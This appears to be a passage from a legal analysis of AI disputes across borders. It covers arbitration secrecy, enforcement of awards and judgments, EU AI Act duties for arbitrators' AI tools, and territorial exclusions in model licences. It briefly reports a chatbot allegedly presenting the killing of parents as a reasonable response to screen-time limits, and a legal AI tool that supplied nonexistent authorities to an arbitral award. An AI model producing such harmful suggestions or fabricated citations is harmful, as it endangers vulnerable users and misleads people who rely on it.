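Secrecy about unsafe AI can do more harm. Suppose the employer's arbitration in Singapore produced emails showing that the developer knew its system marked down women who had taken maternity leave. Other employers might keep using it, and the women they rejected would not learn that they had a claim. The case also would not clarify the AI Act for anyone else. A Spanish judge could ask the European Court of Justice what the Act means, and the answer would be public, but private arbitrators cannot refer questions to that court.

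The Character.AI case shows how much a public lawsuit can reveal at the start. The families' complaint runs to more than 100 pages and includes a chatbot message that, they say, presented killing one's parents as a reasonable response to limits on screen time. A.F. attached it to her Senate testimony. Arbitration might not have kept her son's conversations secret, because she already had them. It would more likely have hidden the internal documents that a company has to hand over during a case.

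A confidentiality clause cannot lawfully keep everything from a regulator. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, an employer that identifies a serious incident must report it to the authority, and serious incidents include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. SIAC's rules also allow disclosures that the law or a regulator requires. But an employer that has discriminated may be slow to recognise an incident, and the authority may not know that there are documents to request.

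Courts do not guarantee openness either, since judges can seal trade secrets and most lawsuits settle. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle cases brought by families in several states, including Texas, without disclosing the terms. By then the allegations had been public for more than a year, whereas in a private arbitration the public may never learn that anyone complained.

California partly remedies this by requiring arbitration companies to publish basic data on their consumer cases, including the name of the business, the type of dispute and the result. A regulator could use this data to notice that the same AI developer keeps appearing, but would still have to gather its own evidence.

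## Enforcing awards and judgments abroad

If the arbitrators in Singapore ordered the Texan developer to pay the Spanish employer and the developer refused, the employer would have to ask an American court to collect the money. The court would first recognise the award, which means accepting it as binding, and then enforce it, if necessary by seizing property. The New York Convention binds more than 170 countries, including Spain, Singapore and the United States. It requires their courts to enforce foreign awards and lets them refuse only on the grounds it lists.

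A mistake of law is not on the list. Most of the grounds concern procedure, such as a party that had no chance to present its case. Four provisions matter most for AI rules:

- Article II(3) applies before there is an award. It is the rule under which a judge in Madrid would normally have to refer the employer's lawsuit to arbitration.
- Article V(1)(e) lets a court refuse an award that is not yet binding or that a court at the seat has annulled. Refusal is optional, and French courts have enforced awards that foreign courts had annulled.
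- Article V(2)(a) lets a court refuse an award on a subject that its own country does not allow arbitrators to decide, such as criminal guilt or divorce.
- Article V(2)(b) lets a court refuse an award that would offend its own country's public policy.

A judge can refuse enforcement on either of the last two grounds even if neither party raises it. Each country defines its own public policy, so a court in Madrid can refuse to enforce an award that a court in Houston might enforce.

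American courts read the public policy exception narrowly. In *Parsons & Whittemore* (1974), an American company had abandoned construction of a paperboard mill in Egypt after the Six-Day War, when Egypt broke off relations with the United States. The company argued that enforcing an award against it would contradict American foreign policy. The Second Circuit enforced the award, holding that the exception applies only when enforcement would violate the United States' most basic notions of morality and justice.

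### Benetton's watches

The leading European case is *Eco Swiss v Benetton International* (1999), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union. In 1986 Benetton licensed Eco Swiss, a Hong Kong company, to make watches and clocks marked "Benetton by Bulova", which Eco Swiss and the American company Bulova could sell. Benetton ended the licence three years early. Arbitrators applying Dutch law held that it must compensate both companies, and in 1995 they set the total at $26.55 million.

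Benetton asked a Dutch court to annul the awards on a ground that nobody had raised during the arbitration. It argued that the licence divided up the market in breach of EU competition law, because it kept Eco Swiss from selling in Italy and Bulova from selling in the other member states. In the Netherlands, a breach of competition law was not generally a breach of public policy.

The Court of Justice ruled that national courts that can annul arbitration awards for breaching national public policy must also annul awards that breach the EU's ban on anti-competitive agreements. Under the treaty, that ban is essential to the internal market, and agreements that break it are automatically void. The Court added that the ban may also count as public policy under the New York Convention.

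The ruling may not have helped Benetton much. Benetton had missed the three-month deadline for challenging the first award, which established its liability, and the Court held that EU law did not require Dutch judges to ignore the deadline. Benetton had also signed the licence that it now called illegal. The public policy exception helps whoever is resisting payment, even if that party broke the law.

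### Light and full review

*Eco Swiss* left open how closely a judge should check an award for a breach of competition rules. A judge doing a light review largely accepts the arbitrators' findings and intervenes only if the breach is obvious, while a judge doing a full review checks whether the arbitrators applied the rules correctly.

French courts became known for reviewing awards lightly. i-law's *Eco-Swiss and the Paris Court of Appeal* identifies *Thalès v Euromissile* (2004) as that court's first application of *Eco Swiss*. Thalès, a defence company, raised competition law only after arbitrators had ordered it to pay damages. The court refused to annul the award because only a flagrant breach would justify annulment, and finding one here would have meant reopening the merits.

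France's highest civil court also upheld light review in *SNF v Cytec* (2008), a dispute over a long-term contract to supply a chemical. Conflict of Laws' *Arbitral Awards Violating European Antitrust Laws French Courts Cannot Help* interprets the judgment to mean that French courts will never find a competition breach where arbitrators merely denied a party damages. The commentary questions why compensation should fall outside public policy, which the court did not explain. French courts have since reviewed awards that may involve corruption or money laundering much more closely.

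In *Tensacciai v Terra Armata* (2006), a case between two Italian companies that had agreed to cooperate on a construction bid, Switzerland's supreme court held that competition law, whether Swiss or foreign, is not part of the public policy for which a Swiss court can annul an award. Choosing a Swiss seat therefore avoids competition-law review at the annulment stage, although a court in the EU can still carry out that review if the winner has to enforce the award there.

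Germany's Federal Court of Justice took the opposite view in a 2022 case about the lease of a quarry (KZB 75/21). It held that judges must fully review how arbitrators applied the central rules of competition law, on both the facts and the law. One reason was that the German competition authority can take part in court cases but has no such role in arbitration. A full review takes time and money that the parties hoped to save by arbitrating.

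Light review of awards works poorly for AI disputes. A judge can often see from a contract that two companies divided up a market, but may learn little from an award about whether a developer tested its ranking system properly. To assess that, the judge would need the test results and technical documents, and probably an expert to explain them.

### A Belgian football club

In 2015 the Belgian football club RFC Seraing sold a Maltese investment company 30 per cent of its economic rights in three players for €300,000. FIFA, football's world governing body, prohibits such deals. It fined the club 150,000 Swiss francs and barred it from registering players for four transfer windows. The Court of Arbitration for Sport in Lausanne largely upheld the penalties, and Switzerland's supreme court let its award stand. When the club argued in Belgium that FIFA's rules broke EU law, a Belgian appeal court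 treated the award as final.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Royal Football Club Seraing* (2025) that Belgium could not give the award that effect until a court in a member state had effectively reviewed it against EU public policy. The reviewing court can accept the arbitrators' findings of fact, but it must be able to check how they interpreted the relevant EU rules and applied them to those facts, and to order a remedy if they were wrong. The Court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-600/23* (2025), calls this "an in-depth review", although the Court also says in the judgment that review may be limited.

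Kuplewatzky (2026) explains the case law as a balance: the court defines public policy broadly but accepts that national courts may limit how closely they review awards. Kuplewatzky works for one of the court's Advocates General, who advise its judges on how to decide cases.

Lawyers can disagree about whether the ruling applies beyond sport. The court's formal answer covers only sports awards, and the court stressed that FIFA imposes arbitration on clubs. But other passages concern any arbitration over economic activity in the Union and say that the people affected must be able to obtain a public policy review. Wolters Kluwer's *Res judicata and “Effective Judicial Review” in (Sports) Arbitration* warns that the ruling invites courts to interfere outside the usual annulment and enforcement proceedings. Review outside those proceedings may be the only European review available to a company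 that lost an arbitration abroad.

### Sanctions on Russia

Sanctions have recently tested the public policy exception. In 2015 a Belgian company, Reibel, took an advance payment from a Russian buyer but never delivered the goods, because Belgium refused an export licence. Arbitrators in Sweden ordered Reibel to return the money with interest. EU sanctions forbid satisfying Russian claims of this kind, so Reibel asked a Swedish court to annul the award.

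The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-802/24* (2026) reports Andrea Biondi's view that this prohibition is part of EU public policy and that a national court must check an award against it even if nobody asks. Noerr's *ECJ’s Advocate General affirms the arbitrability of disputes relating to sanctions* (2026) notes that arbitrators may still hear such claims. The objection therefore falls under Article V(2)(b) of the New York Convention, on public policy, rather than V(2)(a), on subjects that arbitrators may not decide. The opinion does not bind the judges, and the case was still pending in July 2026, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Winning at All Costs* (2026).

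German courts have already refused such awards. The American Arbitration Association's *The View from Europe* reports a Frankfurt case about a Russian company that had paid in advance for polymer alloys. In a Stuttgart case, the court also found that the Russian buyer's arbitrator had failed to disclose a parallel appointment. Buse's *Enforcement of Arbitral Awards and Ordre Public* notes that the nondisclosure objection would survive the end of sanctions, while the public policy objection might not. An objection based on an AI duty could likewise weaken if legislators postponed or repealed the duty.

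### AI safety duties as public policy

No court appears to have decided whether an award that ignores the AI Act offends public policy. Under the test in *Seraing*, EU public policy includes rules that are essential to the Union's legal order or of fundamental importance for its tasks, whether they come from the treaties or ordinary legislation. The Act plausibly qualifies because its purposes include protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. Daily Jus' *Columbia Arbitration Day 2026* (2026) describes how the court extended public policy from competition law to consumer protection. If an unfair clause in a phone contract can defeat an award, the Act's ban on social scoring presumably can too.

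Pabakhsh (2025), in *AI in Arbitration*, argues that courts could also refuse to enforce awards if the arbitrators' own use of AI broke the Act. But the argument relies mainly on the right to a fair hearing, so it does not show that a developer's duties to test its product are public policy.

There are good arguments on the other side. *Eco Swiss* relied partly on a treaty article that voids illegal agreements, and the AI Act has no equivalent. Regulators can still fine the developer after an award in its favour, and an award that divides a loss between two companies does not put an unsafe system back into use. In *Clashing Frameworks*, Migliorini and Ilhão Moreira (2025) add that the EU court has repeatedly favoured party autonomy and limited EU interference with commercial arbitration.

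National courts can also be cautious about overturning awards on the basis of important EU rules. Daily Jus' *Paris Court of Appeal Preserves Contractual Autonomy Against State Aid Claims* (2026) reports that the court upheld an award ordering Romania to compensate the Austrian company OMV, despite a challenge based on the EU treaties' restrictions on state subsidies.

Whether a court in the EU enforces an award should depend on what the award orders, much as it does when a judge decides whether to uphold a contract that breaks the Act. The court should refuse to enforce an award that requires a company to keep using a banned system, but should probably enforce one that only applies a liability cap between two businesses. An award ordering an employer to pay for a recruitment system that never passed the required checks is again the harder case. The employer might do better to argue sex discrimination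 than a breach of the Act, because equal treatment of women and men is a long-established fundamental right in EU law and does not depend on how courts classify the Act.

### Where the winner has to collect

Suppose the arbitrators order the developer to repay €300,000 in licence fees. Its assets are in Texas, so the award would have to be enforced there, and an American court would apply American public policy, which does not bar an ordinary refund. The AI Act would affect the outcome only if the arbitrators had taken it into account.

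Suppose Spain's regulator has taken the system off the market and the arbitrators order the employer to pay two more years of fees. The employer's assets are in Spain, so the developer would have to ask a Spanish court to enforce the award, and that court could check it against EU public policy, though only within limits. Since 2020 Spain's Constitutional Court has repeatedly criticised Madrid judges for using public policy to reopen the merits of awards. If the employer also had a bank account in New York, the developer could collect there instead, and a refusal in Madrid would not bind the American judge.

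A third possibility is that the employer proves a loss of €2 million but the arbitrators apply the cap and award only €100,000. If the employer then persuaded a court to refuse enforcement, it would lose the €100,000. Its complaint is that the arbitrators rejected the other €1.9 million, and that rejection needs no enforcement.

### When the arbitrators reject the claim

The public policy exception works least well when the arbitrators dismiss the entire claim, because the winner then has nothing to enforce, as when an antitrust claim fails in Japan. Even if the arbitrators ignored the AI Act, no European judge will see the award unless the employer starts another case.

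The employer could ask a Singapore court to annul the award, normally within three months, but Singapore courts interpret the public policy ground for annulment narrowly. In *AJU v AJT* (2011), a company argued that a settlement was an illegal bargain to stop a criminal prosecution in Thailand. The arbitrators had rejected that allegation, and Singapore's Court of Appeal upheld their award without reopening the question. An argument that the arbitrators misjudged the developer's duties under European law would probably fail too.

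The employer could also sue the developer again in Madrid. The developer would reply that the award had settled the matter, but would have to ask the judge to recognise the award. The judge would then check whether recognition was compatible with Spanish and EU public policy, and *Seraing* would help the employer if it extends to commercial arbitration.

Even a refusal to recognise the award might not be enough for the employer. The arbitration agreement would still exist, so the developer could invoke Article II(3) and ask the judge to send the dispute back to arbitrators. If the Spanish judge kept the case and ordered the developer to pay, the employer would still have to collect in Texas, where a court can refuse to recognise a foreign judgment if the parties had agreed to settle the dispute outside that foreign court.

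A large employer might think this worth trying for €2 million, but a self-employed translator in Valencia who lost work because of a faulty AI tool probably would not. She used the tool in her trade, so she lacks the consumer protections that let the woman in Seville ignore an arbitration clause.

Legislators could reduce the problem by requiring arbitration of certain AI disputes to have its seat in the Union, so that the losing party could seek annulment before a European court. The court in *Seraing* noted that sports associations could set up their arbitration this way. Or legislators could reserve some AI claims for courts. Judges in that country could then hear those claims without waiting for an award that might never come before them.

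### Court judgments and the Hague conventions

No treaty on enforcing court judgments is as widely accepted as the New York Convention is for arbitral awards. The Hague Conference, which drafted the code on choice of law, has produced two narrower treaties.

HCCH's *Hague Convention on Choice of Court Agreements* (2005) supports forum-selection clauses. The chosen court must normally hear the case, other courts must normally decline it, and other member countries must enforce the resulting judgment. A court may refuse to enforce a judgment that is manifestly incompatible with its public policy. The convention applies to exclusive clauses in civil and commercial matters, but excludes consumer contracts, employment contracts, and individuals' claims for personal injury.

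The 2005 convention bound 38 states and the EU in March (HCCH, 2026). Singapore is bound, but the United States has signed without ratifying. If the licence named Singapore's courts, the developer could use the convention to enforce a Singapore judgment against the employer's assets in Spain, but the employer's ability to collect from the developer in Texas would depend on Texas law. A Singapore judgment dismissing the employer's claim would raise the same difficulty as an award dismissing it.

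The second treaty, HCCH's *Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Judgments* (2019), does not require a forum clause. It entered into force in September 2023 and by July 2026 bound the United Kingdom, Ukraine, Uruguay, Albania, Montenegro, Andorra and the EU (except Denmark). HCCH lists the United States as a signatory only, and China has not signed.

This treaty would do little for the rejected applicant in Madrid, even if the United States ratified it and a Spanish court ordered the developer to compensate her. The treaty excludes privacy judgments, so it would not cover compensation for misuse of her data. It covers other non-contract claims mainly where somebody suffered physical injury or property damage and the act that directly caused the harm took place in the country that gave the judgment. The applicant's loss was a chance at a job, and the developer would argue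 that the relevant act took place in Texas, where it designed the system.

She would have a better chance if the developer had a Spanish branch whose activities gave rise to the claim, or if the developer had argued the merits in Spain without contesting the court's jurisdiction. A court could still refuse to enforce a judgment that was manifestly incompatible with its public policy, or any part that awarded more than compensation for actual loss. The treaty does not prevent enforcement under national law, so even without American ratification she could ask a Texas court to apply the state's own rules on foreign judgments.

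### Why regulators' fines stay outside

None of these treaties would help Spain collect an AI Act fine in Texas. The New York Convention covers arbitral awards, and both Hague conventions cover only civil or commercial matters. The 2019 treaty also excludes administrative matters. A government agency can still use it to enforce a judgment on an ordinary contract, such as one for an unpaid software bill. But if a developer challenged its fine in a Spanish court and lost, the judgment would still be administrative, so the treaty would not cover it.

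National law generally leads to the same result. In *The Antelope* (1825), the US Supreme Court wrote that "the courts of no country execute the penal laws of another." Texas's statute on foreign money judgments excludes fines and other penalties. Countries can make exceptions by agreement, as EU members have done for some criminal and traffic fines.

Whether a payment is a penalty depends on who receives it and why, not on its label. In *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892), a New York statute made a company officer liable for the company's debts because he had signed a false statement about its capital. A creditor won a judgment against him, but Maryland's courts refused to enforce it because they considered it a penalty. The Supreme Court disagreed because the money went to a private person with a claim, rather than to the state as punishment for a public wrong. By that test, compensation for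 the applicant would probably not be a penalty, but the Spanish regulator's fine plainly would be.

The rule protects companies that ignore sensible safety laws, and it has hindered the collection of European fines against the American facial-recognition company Clearview AI. It also protects companies from governments that punish chatbots for political criticism. To enforce Spain's fines, a Texas judge would need a way to distinguish sensible safety laws from punishment for political criticism, and treaties on AI enforcement could provide one. Until then, Spain would have to look for assets within its reach, such as licence fees that Spanish customers still owe the developer.

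## Choosing a seat to avoid rules on AI used by arbitrators

The arbitrators in Singapore may use AI themselves, perhaps to summarise thousands of emails or to draft the award. The EU AI Act regulates some of that software, so companies might choose a seat outside the EU to keep their arbitrators free of its rules.

### Which tools are high-risk

Point 8(a) of Annex III of the Act lists as high-risk those AI systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. It also covers systems meant "to be used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution". Recital 61 limits this second group to systems used in proceedings whose outcome has legal effects for the parties. That includes arbitration, because an award binds the parties, but usually not mediation, because a mediator cannot impose a settlement.

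The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains how the Commission reads this provision. The arbitration scholar Maxi Scherer discusses the draft in *We Still Need to Talk About the EU AI Act* (Kluwer Arbitration Blog, 2026). Under the draft, a tool is high-risk if it drafts a decision, or selects precedents and suggests how they apply, even when a human makes the final decision. Software that transcribes a hearing or builds a chronology from the evidence is not high-risk.

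Article 6(3) also exempts some tools that would otherwise be high-risk, if they pose no significant risk and do not materially influence the decision. The tool must perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has finished, detect departures from earlier decisions, or do preparatory work. In *How Does the EU AI Act Apply to Arbitration?*, Lüttenberg, Beimel and Heetkamp (2025) think preparatory work includes summarising facts and searching for case law, so most tools arbitrators use would be exempt. Migliorini and Ilhão Moreira are less sure, because a summary can shape what an arbitrator notices.

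The Commission wants a narrow exemption. According to Cuatrecasas, a tool loses the exemption if it is part of a larger system whose combined output materially influences a decision. An assistant that searches the file, summarises it and then drafts the reasoning would therefore probably be high-risk as a whole.

The exemption's risk test mentions only the health, safety and fundamental rights of natural persons. Lüttenberg and colleagues therefore suggest that the exemption may apply more broadly when both parties are companies. But software that drafts an award influences the outcome whoever the parties are.

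These duties start on 2 December 2027, as do those for recruitment software, and the same exemption applies to tools already on the market. The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators (Ciarb) expects the final guidelines at the end of 2026 (*We have signed a letter to the EU Commission about AI*, 2026).

### Who has the duties

The company that makes a high-risk tool is its provider, and must test, document and register it. An arbitrator who uses the tool is a deployer, and must ensure that a competent person oversees it, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and inform the authorities if certain serious risks arise. Informing the authorities could conflict with her promise to keep the case confidential.

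Migliorini and Ilhão Moreira think that she would also have to explain the tool's role to the parties. Lüttenberg and colleagues point out that the Act requires individuals, but not companies, to be informed about high-risk systems. The Spanish employer might therefore have to ask for disclosure in the arbitration agreement.

An arbitrator who uses a general chatbot such as ChatGPT to apply the law might even become a provider. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. A literal reading could require a lawyer working alone to document a model that she cannot inspect. The legal scholar Marion Ho-Dac, replying to the blog post *Migliorini and Ilhão Moreira on the EU AI Act and Arbitration*, considers that reading unlikely to prevail in practice.

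The two authors also warn that the Act's fines could ruin an individual arbitrator. That risk looks smaller than they suggest, because EU law usually counts self-employed people as small businesses, whose fines for breaching these duties cannot exceed 3 per cent of turnover. An arbitrator with a turnover of €400,000 could then be fined at most €12,000.

Arbitral institutions have objected to the draft guidelines, which count them among the bodies that resolve disputes. Aceris Law's *Who Bears Responsibility for AI in Arbitration?* (2026) describes a joint letter of 23 July from sixteen institutions, including the ICC's court and the London Court of International Arbitration. The institutions argue that the draft risks placing duties on the wrong party, because they administer cases while tribunals decide them. They also note that the draft leaves out bodies that only administer courts.

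The objection is sound for an institution that collects fees and forwards documents. But institutions also decide some matters themselves, such as whether to remove an arbitrator for bias, and Aceris Law asks whether software that helps with those decisions would count as administrative. The objection is even weaker for an institution that builds a tool for deciding cases.

### The AAA's AI Arbitrator

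The American Arbitration Association (AAA), which signed the letter, offers such a tool. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports that the AAA's AI Arbitrator handles low-value construction disputes using documents alone, if both parties agree. The software analyses the claims and evidence and drafts a recommended award. A human arbitrator reviews the draft and issues the final award. The AAA says the tool shortens a case from 60–75 days to 30–45 days, and expects to extend the service to consumer and employment disputes.

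Aceris Law considers it unclear whether the service would be high-risk under the Act, partly because a human finalises the award. The draft guidelines suggest fairly clearly that it would be, since they list software that drafts decisions as high-risk. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reads them as saying that human involvement does not by itself stop a system from being high-risk. The AAA would then have a provider's duties if it offered the service in the Union, and possibly if somebody used the resulting awards there.

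Other institutions have automated less. JAMS offers AI transcription, and the Guangzhou Arbitration Commission in China has an AI secretary that can transcribe and summarise hearings.

### Whether a foreign seat avoids the Act

Suppose the Spanish employer nominates a professor who lives in Madrid, the Texan developer nominates a lawyer in Houston, and a Singaporean presides. In 2028 all three use the same high-risk tool to draft the award. The professor is a deployer located in the Union so, on the wording of Article 2, the Act covers her wherever the seat is. It covers the other two only if somebody uses the tool's output in the Union.

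Applying different rules to members of one tribunal would be awkward. Lüttenberg and colleagues consider using the seat as a common test, so that the Act would apply to all three arbitrators if the seat were Madrid and to none if it were Singapore. They doubt that the Act allows this, because Article 2 refers to where deployers are located and the Act is meant to protect people throughout the Union.

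The output rule has several possible meanings here. Somebody might use the output in the Union if:

- the arbitration has its seat there, even if every arbitrator works abroad;
- one of the parties is there;
- the institution administering the case is there; or
- the winner enforces the award against assets there.

Enforcement is a poor test on its own because the arbitrators use the tool before anyone knows who will win or where the winner will choose to collect. If the arbitrators reject the employer's claim, nobody has an award to enforce.

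The location of a party is a better test, at least when the award imposes an obligation on that party. Lüttenberg and colleagues find support for this test in the part of Article 2 that covers affected people in the Union. That support is limited because this part identifies who has rights under the Act and does not define what it means to use an output. A more basic objection is that the arbitrators use the AI's draft in Singapore and send only their own decision to Spain. This objection is weakest when the arbitrators copy most of the draft into the award.

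A court could reasonably ask whether the arbitrators should have foreseen that the award would govern someone's conduct in the Union. Arbitrators hearing a Spanish employer's claim plainly should foresee this. The draft guidelines do not address the question, as Scherer notes in the Kluwer Arbitration Blog post.

The legal scholar Adrian Briggs, commenting on Migliorini and Ilhão Moreira's post, asked why anyone would now agree to arbitrate in an EU member state. But on most of these readings, moving only the seat would achieve little. Companies would gain more by also choosing arbitrators who live outside the EU, because Spain's regulator would struggle to find out what software they had used and to collect a fine.

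### A Belgian and a German company arbitrate in the United States

Even if the Act applies, a breach might not affect the award. Pabakhsh considers a hypothetical case in which a Belgian technology company and a German one agree to arbitrate in the United States. The arbitration centre gives the tribunal an AI tool that does not meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The tool helps draft the award but cannot explain its conclusions. The award gives no meaningful reasons for several important findings, and the tribunal does not disclose how far it relied on the tool or show that a human checked the output. The winner then asks a Belgian court to enforce the award.

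Pabakhsh's first ground for refusing to enforce an award is Article V(1)(d) of the New York Convention. It applies when the tribunal or its procedure departed from the parties' agreement or, if they had no agreement on the point, from the law of the country where the arbitration took place. The AI Act is neither part of the companies' agreement nor American law, so a breach of the Act is not enough. The loser would need to show that the companies had agreed to human decision-makers but had in substance received a machine's decision, an argument that could succeed whether or not the Act was breached.

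The choice of seat matters more here than it did under Article 2. If the seat is Brussels, the loser could argue that the Act was part of the law governing the procedure, at least if the companies had not agreed otherwise. Companies that want the Act's protection in an American arbitration can require in their agreement that any AI tool comply with it. A breach of the Act would then also breach the agreed procedure.

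Pabakhsh also relies on a Belgian rule about awards without proper reasons. The Convention does not list missing reasons as a ground for refusing enforcement, and Belgium cannot add that ground for an American award, so the losing party would have to object on procedural or public policy grounds. The objection should also concern the award, not the software, because an award can be well or badly reasoned whether or not the arbitrator used an opaque tool.

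The remaining ground is public policy. Pabakhsh invokes the right to a fair hearing in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and cites *Dutco*, in which France's highest civil court annulled an award because the parties had not had an equal say in forming the tribunal. That inequality made the procedure itself unfair, but many breaches of the AI Act do not. Both companies could still have had a fair hearing if the toolmaker forgot to register its product, or if an arbitrator deleted the logs after five months.

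If the tribunal adopted the tool's findings without checking them, or relied on material that neither company had a chance to answer, the Belgian court would have good reason to refuse enforcement. The court could use the Act as a guide to proper human oversight. But the loser would first have to find out what happened in private deliberations, and the arbitrators may lawfully have deleted their logs by the time the winner goes to court.

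### Awards that cited invented cases

A Canadian court has annulled an award because of an arbitrator's use of AI, without needing an AI statute. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls it the first publicly reported case of its kind. A medical clinic claimed 1,225,000 Canadian dollars from a Quebec health authority. In August 2025 the sole arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, dismissed the claim because the clinic had missed a 90-day deadline. None of the legal sources in his award existed, including three court decisions and a scholarly article.

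In April 2026 the Quebec Superior Court annulled the award, holding that Jeanniot had improperly delegated his decision. Schafler, Howie and colleagues (2026), in *Superior Court of Québec*, describe the delegation as a serious breach of the agreed procedure, a ground close to Article V(1)(d) of the Convention. The court rejected a public policy argument because an error of law is not a ground for annulment. It added that an award could survive minor use of AI, or some wrong references, if the reasoning did not depend on them.

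Jeanniot told *Global Arbitration Review* that he had written the award himself and then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities, which he did not check. On that account, a toolmaker in Europe might argue that the software was exempt under Article 6(3) because it only improved work a person had already finished. A regulator could answer that finding precedents is legal research. Even if the toolmaker won and the Act did not treat this use of AI as high-risk, a court could still annul an award over it.

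A consumer named LaPaglia lost an arbitration against the video game company Valve and asked a federal court in California to annul the award. *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*, from the Silicon Valley Arbitration and Mediation Center (SVAMC), sets out his evidence. The arbitrator had issued 29 pages within 15 days over the holidays, had mentioned using ChatGPT for writing, and had included facts that were not in the record. LaPaglia also relied on ChatGPT's opinion that AI had probably written the award, which is poor evidence. In December 2025 the court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, partly because the claim was worth less than $75,000, so it did not decide whether the arbitrator's alleged use of AI justified annulling the award.

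The law professor David Horton doubts that one invented citation would be enough to overturn an award in the United States, Bloomberg Government reports. In January 2026 California's Senate passed a bill to stop arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI, but Horton warned that the federal arbitration statute might override a complete ban. English law lets a party challenge an award if a serious irregularity caused substantial injustice. Mayer Brown thinks this could apply if a tribunal cited invented authorities in its award without letting the parties respond. A company that chooses a seat outside the EU to avoid the AI Act may therefore still lose its award if the arbitrator lets software decide.

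### Whether to exempt commercial arbitration

Migliorini and Ilhão Moreira want the Commission to remove commercial arbitration from the high-risk list but keep consumer disputes on it. They argue that the EU has traditionally left arbitral procedure to the parties and national law, and that commercial parties are usually experienced and well advised. The Act's oversight duty is an obstacle for two such companies that want a quick decision from software with little human review. Confidentiality also makes the rules hard to enforce, so careful arbitrators might bear the costs of complying while careless ones go unnoticed.

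The Commission could make this change under Article 7(3) only if the systems no longer pose significant risks and removing them would not reduce the overall level of protection. The parties' experience does not establish either point. An experienced company cannot correct an invented precedent that it first sees in a final award. Commercial arbitration also includes people with little bargaining power, such as the self-employed translator in Valencia.

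Ho-Dac argues that the Act already makes allowances, since arbitrators will mostly have a deployer's lighter duties and toolmakers can use the Article 6(3) exemption. She adds that regular use of generative AI affects people's own judgment, which is a reason for safeguards when they decide disputes. Migliorini replied that she hoped a common-sense reading would prevail, but that arbitration could not bear the uncertainty in the meantime. Appleton (2026), an arbitration practitioner and scholar, argues in *EU AI Act High Risk Guidelines Consultation Letter* that arbitration belongs in the high-risk category.

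Clearer guidelines would meet much of that concern without a full exemption, and the paper proposes them as a second-best solution. The sixteen institutions also asked for less than a full exemption. According to Ciarb, their letter accepts that the duties apply to systems tribunals use for decision-making, and asks the Commission to exclude purely administrative software.

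## Licences that exclude territories or uses

A developer can also try to stay outside a law by refusing to license its product where that law applies. The AI Act covers companies that place a general-purpose model on the EU market, so a developer that licenses its model to nobody in the EU can argue that it has not placed the model on that market. These exclusions matter most for *open-weight* models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers a model learned in training) for people to download and run. After publication, developers have little control over the model except through the licence.

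### Meta's and Tencent's exclusions

Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) covers two models, Scout and Maverick, which are both multimodal (they process images as well as text). The policy grants no rights in multimodal models to individuals "domiciled in" the EU or to companies with their "principal place of business" there. This exclusion does not apply to end users of products that contain the models.

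Llama 4's EU restriction depends on where the licensee is based, not where the model is used. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* confirms that a company based outside the EU may sell products containing the models to European customers. Staff in its EU office may also work on them, but a separate European affiliate may not. A start-up in Madrid therefore cannot build a product on Llama 4, but a competitor in Austin can build the same product and sell it in Madrid.

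In July 2024 Meta told the news site Axios that it would keep its next multimodal models out of the EU because regulation there was unpredictable. Axios reported that the company was worried less about the AI Act than about data protection law, which restricted training on Europeans' posts. If that was the concern, a licence clause excluding the EU does little to resolve it, because the training is finished before anyone downloads the model.

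Tencent (2025) goes further in the licence for its image generator Hunyuan Image 3.0, which "does not apply in the European Union, United Kingdom and South Korea". Any use there is "unlicensed and unauthorized". The ban also covers the model's output, much as the AI Act covers the output of AI systems. An advertising agency in Tokyo could make a poster with the model but not display it in Paris. Hong Kong law governs the licence, and disputes must go to Hong Kong's courts.

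The licence gives no reasons for the exclusions. Avoiding AI legislation cannot fully explain them, because they cover the United Kingdom, which had no general AI statute when Tencent released the model in September 2025. In May 2024 Tencent had licensed HunyuanDiT, an earlier image generator, for use worldwide.

Several other developers released open-weight models in 2025 without any territorial exclusion. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence and OpenAI released its gpt-oss models under Apache 2.0, both standard permissive software licences. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K2 added only a requirement that very large businesses display the model's name. A European company that Meta or Tencent excludes can therefore often use another model.

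### When another company brings the model to Europe

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) cover the case where a laboratory supplies a model to a company outside the Union, which builds it into an AI system and sells the system in the Union. The Commission treats the model as placed on the Union market when that sale happens. The laboratory is the model's provider unless it has excluded distribution and use in the Union "in a clear and unequivocal way", including inside other companies' systems. If it has, the company that sold the system becomes the provider of both the model and the system.

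Tencent's exclusion probably passes this test, but Meta's probably fails, because Meta's FAQ permits the sales that the exclusion would have to forbid to pass. If it fails, Meta would remain the provider of Llama 4 when an American company sells a product containing the model in Spain.

A company that becomes a model's provider in this way will usually have broken its licence already, because a laboratory that allowed the sale would not have clearly excluded the EU. The company may have broken the licence unknowingly, because it may not know which model is inside a component it bought. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank, notes that AI supply chains are often far more complex than the roles in the Act.

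The guidelines are not binding, and this part fits the Act's text poorly. The Act defines a model's provider as someone who develops it or has it developed, and who places it on the market under their own name. A company that only downloaded a finished model has neither developed it nor had it developed. The Commission argues that all general-purpose models used in the Union should comply with the Act. A court might accept that reasoning, or it might decide that the laboratory is still the provider or that the model has no provider.

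### A provider without training records

Suppose the Texan developer built its CV-ranking system on a model from a laboratory in Toronto. The laboratory's licence forbids all use in the EU, but in 2028 the developer supplies the system to the Spanish employer anyway. The developer already has the high-risk duties for the ranking system. On the Commission's reading, it also has the duties for the model.

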